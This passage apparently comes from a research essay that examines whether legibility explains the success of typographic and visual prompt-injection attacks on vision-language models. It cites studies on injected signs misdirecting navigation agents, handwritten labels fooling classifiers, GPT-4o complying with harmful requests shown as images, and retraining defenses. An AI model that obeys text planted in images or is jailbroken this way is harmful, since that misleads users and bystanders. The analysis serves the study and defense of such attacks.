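With ten font sizes left, a correlation has to be beyond about ±0.63 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Only Claude's correlation, at 0.80, is significant, and it has the opposite sign from what the legibility explanation predicts. It depends heavily on Claude's slightly high success rate at 10 pixels and drops to 0.40 without that size, so it isn't evidence that clearer text works worse.

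The distance can separate unreadable text from readable text, but it is little help in distinguishing among readable sizes. This is more a weakness of the measure than of the hypothesis. Once a model reads nearly everything, the first factor is close to 1, so under the hypothesis success should level off, as it does.

The tests with blur, rotation and other changes to 20-pixel text are broader evidence, because they damage the letters in different ways. In these tests, the correlations range from −0.72 to −0.89 with JinaCLIP and from −0.63 to −0.99 with the Qwen embedding model. The paper describes all of them as significant, but the −0.63 correlation for GPT-4o narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.052).

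The distance also changes for reasons unrelated to legibility. Adding noise to 20-pixel text lowered JinaCLIP's distance from 1.110 to 1.078, below the distance for clean 28-pixel text. Noise doesn't make letters clearer, and it didn't raise attack success.

The distance also doesn't reliably predict which requests will succeed. The 1,000 requests came from four prompt families, all set in the same font at the same size. On GPT-4o, the family with the smallest average distance (1.07) never succeeded, while another with an average distance of 1.12 succeeded 38.4% of the time. Whether the model refuses the request probably matters much more in this case than whether it can read the text. *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes* (Balakrishnan and Mendapara, 2026), a follow-up that changed the distance directly, found mixed gains and concluded that success depends on both factors.

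### How well a model copies the text

Ling and colleagues came closer to measuring reading itself. They had a model extract the text from an image and recorded how much probability it gave to each correct token, which is a word or part of a word. The cross-entropy of a token is

−log p

where p is that probability. A token the model is 90% sure of scores 0.11, and one to which it gives only a 10% chance scores 2.3. They added up the scores along the text and averaged the totals over several images, so a low number means the model finds the text easy to read.

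The researchers measured the cross-entropy of 100 texts and how often each one misled ten models. Texts with lower cross-entropy tended to succeed more often, though the paper gives no correlation coefficient. The researchers also put three of the texts on the same object in the same real-world location. The text with the lowest cross-entropy had the highest success rate, and the one with the highest cross-entropy never succeeded.

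This fits the hypothesis, but the comparison is between wordings, not capture conditions. A common, plain phrase is easier for a language model to predict and may also be easier to understand and follow, so wording can affect both factors at once. The paper reports no cross-entropy figures for the sign at night or from the side, where they would be most useful.

The scoring also has two problems. It sums cross-entropy over tokens, so a text of ten tokens gets twice the cross-entropy of a text of five, even if the model is equally sure of every token. And when the model's copy and the original differ in length, only the overlapping part counts. If the model copies two words out of ten and then stops, it is scored on only those two, so a text it mostly missed can look readable. Averaging the score per token and counting missing words as errors would fix both problems.

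### Same rating, different success

The ten volunteers' readability ratings, from 1 (very blurry) to 5 (very clear), cover many more conditions. The table groups the vehicle-trial conditions by rating and gives the average attack success rate across the six models.

| Rating | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 metre 93%, smooth floor 92%, front view 92%, paper bag 92%, day 91%, 20° angle 91%, 2 metres 90%, dusk 89%, screen 83%, book 81%, poster 69% |
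| 4 | Brick and stone road 77%, 3 metres 77%, 45° angle 71% |
| 3 | Night 86%, 4 metres 60%, 60° angle 15% |
| 2 | Grass 41%, 5 metres 23% |

The conditions rated 4 are the study's best evidence for the hypothesis. Camera shake, distance and a slanted view damage text in different ways, yet the success rates are within 6 points of each other.

Night, a distance of 4 metres and a 60° angle all had the worst legibility rating, 3. Across the six models, attack success was 55–97% at night, 36–71% at 4 metres and only 3–31% at 60°. These ranges should be similar if human legibility fully explained the results.

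Rounding could account for some of this. The smallest simulated text is rated 2 in the results, while the paper's text gives it a score of 36, apparently out of 100. The whole-number ratings are therefore probably rounded averages, so a 3 could be anything from 2.5 to 3.5. But rounding can't explain why the sign at 60° did worse than both conditions rated 2, or why the sign at night did better than everything rated 4.

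The ratings also measure how clear a picture looks, which isn't quite the same as whether someone can read it. A dark photograph looks unclear on a screen, but the difference between ink and paper may remain in the pixel values, which are what a model processes. That could be why darkness lowered the volunteers' ratings more than it affected the models.

Legibility ratings can also overestimate attack success. Turning the text by 45° in the simulators roughly halved success but didn't lower the ratings at all.

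None of this refutes the hypothesis, which is about what the model can read. The obvious next step is to show each model the same photographs twice, once with the navigation task and once with a request to copy out the text. The existing results can be used to predict how many signs the models will copy correctly. At 1 metre, where the text was large and clear, attack success averaged 93%. If the models read every sign at that distance, and the signs they read in other conditions were just as persuasive, they must have read about 92% of the signs at night, 64% at 4 metres and 16% at 60°.

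If the copying test came out near those figures, the models' own ability to read the signs would explain the gap, and the volunteers' ratings would have been the wrong measure. But if the models could copy half of the signs at 60°, the attack would have worked with only about 29% of the signs they could read, and the angle would be doing something besides making the words harder to read. Perhaps the models give less weight to a sign that faces away because it looks as if it's meant for someone else.

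A copying test would probably overestimate how much the model reads during the attack, because asking for the text prompts the model to look for it, while a model given a navigation task may miss the sign entirely. Contrastive models can't copy text at all, and it's debatable what "reading" means for them. *Textural or Textual* (Wang and Ma, 2025) tests whether these models encode the meaning of a written word or mainly the shapes of its letters, using words that look alike but differ in meaning and words that look different but mean the same.

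### Two layers, one reader

*Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, from September 2026, shows how much human and model reading can differ. It uses 300 images in which every letter position holds two letters, one drawn in thin, sharp outlines and the other in soft shading. The outlined letters spell one phrase and the shaded letters another of the same length.

Ten people and six recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic transcribed the images at two sizes. A transcription counted as correct only if it matched the whole phrase. The models' scores below cover two prompts, a plain request to transcribe and a longer one that explained the two layers.

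| Image size | Layer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 pixels | Outlined | 99.7% | 80.3–99.7% |
| 512 × 512 pixels | Shaded | 96.3% | 0–1% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Outlined | 0% | 0% |
| 64 × 64 pixels | Shaded | 98.7% | 93.7–100% |

At the larger size, people read both the outlined and the shaded letters, while the models read only the outlined ones. The models read the shaded letters almost perfectly once the image is small enough for the outlines to disappear, so the sharp outlines seem to prevent them from reading the shaded letters whenever both are present.

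This result is hard to explain with any simple scale of legibility. Shrinking an image usually makes text harder to read, but here it raises the models' rate from almost nothing to nearly 100%. A volunteer would call the shaded text readable at both sizes, which would wrongly predict how the models respond at the larger size.

In the same study, when the instructions said that there were two texts, Gemini 3.6 Flash returned an average of 1.87 texts per image, up from 1.02. Its second text was almost never right. Across the models, some of the extra answers contained a few correct shaded letters with the rest filled in, but most had nothing to do with the image. A copying test therefore needs blank signs to measure how often a model invents words when asked for them.

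How far this applies to ordinary signs is less clear. The images all show English text in one unusual font, and participants could move closer or farther away, which makes a blurry layer easier to pick out. Nobody tested whether either layer could change a model's answer to another question. A sticky note has only one layer of writing, so humans and models probably agree much more when reading one.

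### Read but not followed

Even a perfect measure of reading ability wouldn't explain why typographic attacks fool some models and not others, because nearly all models can read clean text. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reading ≠ Seeing*, tested 15 vision-language models and report that such models read text in images almost perfectly, although they are poor at recognising visual properties such as font style.

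GPT-4o lost only 2.7 points to the handwritten notes in SCAM, while Gemma 3 12B lost 47. If this gap came only from how many notes each model could read, GPT-4o would have to read about one note for every eighteen that Gemma reads. Difficult handwriting can't explain GPT-4o's small loss, because it also lost only 4.9 points to the same words in clean digital type. GPT-4o almost certainly reads most of the notes and still names the object.

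A model that reads better can even lose less. In an appendix, Westerhoff and colleagues compare the LLaVA models' reading ability using TextVQA, a set of questions about text in photographs. The 34-billion-parameter version reads better than the 7-billion-parameter one (69% against 64–65%) and loses far less on SCAM. The trend isn't smooth, though, because the 13-billion-parameter version is in between on reading (67%) but loses slightly more on SCAM than the smallest.

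The older *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) found the opposite, that models with stronger character recognition were more vulnerable to instruction attacks. I don't see a contradiction, since the outcome depends on both how well a model reads the text and how it treats what it reads. A model can't follow an instruction it hasn't read, so among weak readers, better reading should make attacks more successful. Among models that already read well, success depends on how they treat the text.

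In several comparisons, the success rate differed even though the letters were roughly the same. GPT-4o complied with harmful requests more than four times as often when they were typed as when they were shown as images. If legibility alone explained this gap, GPT-4o would have to be failing to read almost four-fifths of the image requests, which were in clear black type. That is unlikely, because making the letters larger barely changed the success rate.

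Language has a similar effect. Ling and colleagues also tried instructions in French and Spanish, which use nearly the same letters as English. GPT-4 Turbo's success rate fell from 98% in English to 24% in French and 23% in Spanish, while GPT-4o's fell only from 95% to 87% and 88%. Some of the drop could come from the scoring, because a response that followed the instruction but was in a different language from the target word would count as a failure. Even so, the shapes of the letters seem unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-4 Turbo's.

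The cleanest attempt to separate the two factors is the benchmark in *Read or Ignore?* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025). It uses photographs that already contained text and has two kinds of question about each scene, one about an object, with four answer options, and one about the writing. Models answer both kinds with and without an added misleading word, which software drew in a random size, colour and position away from the existing text. These are the scores for LLaVA 1.5 7B before and after two kinds of retraining.

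| Version | Object, clean | Object, misleading word | Text, clean | Text, misleading word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Trained only on object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained on both kinds | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

Both kinds of retraining remove the drop in performance on object questions. The first makes the model worse at reading, but the second makes it slightly better. The pictures and letters are the same in every row, so legibility to a person hasn't changed.

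The text questions, however, are about writing that was already in the scene, not about the added word. The retrained model may have learned to recognise words that software has pasted in and skip reading them. That would lower the first factor for the added word, not the second. Asking the model to copy out the added word would show whether it did.

Waseda and colleagues also varied how closely the wrong word was related to the real object. The original 7-billion-parameter model scored 75.9% with distant words and 71.5% with close ones, while the 13-billion-parameter version scored 70.2% and 66.2%. The effect is small but in the same direction in both models. Meaning is the most likely cause, because the software chose the words' size, colour and position at random.

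None of these results contradicts the legibility hypothesis, which is about capture conditions, not models, languages or word choice. A result would contradict it only if a capture condition changed how much a word influences the model after the model has read it. The strange result for Llama 3.2 90B on a screen might be such a case.

Legibility may also fail to explain the results when conditions hide the object, at least for label attacks. If fog or shadow covers a clock but leaves the word "taxi" readable, the model has less visual evidence that contradicts the word. It is as likely to read the word as before, or slightly less likely, but more likely to be swayed by it, so the attack could succeed more often even though the photograph is worse.
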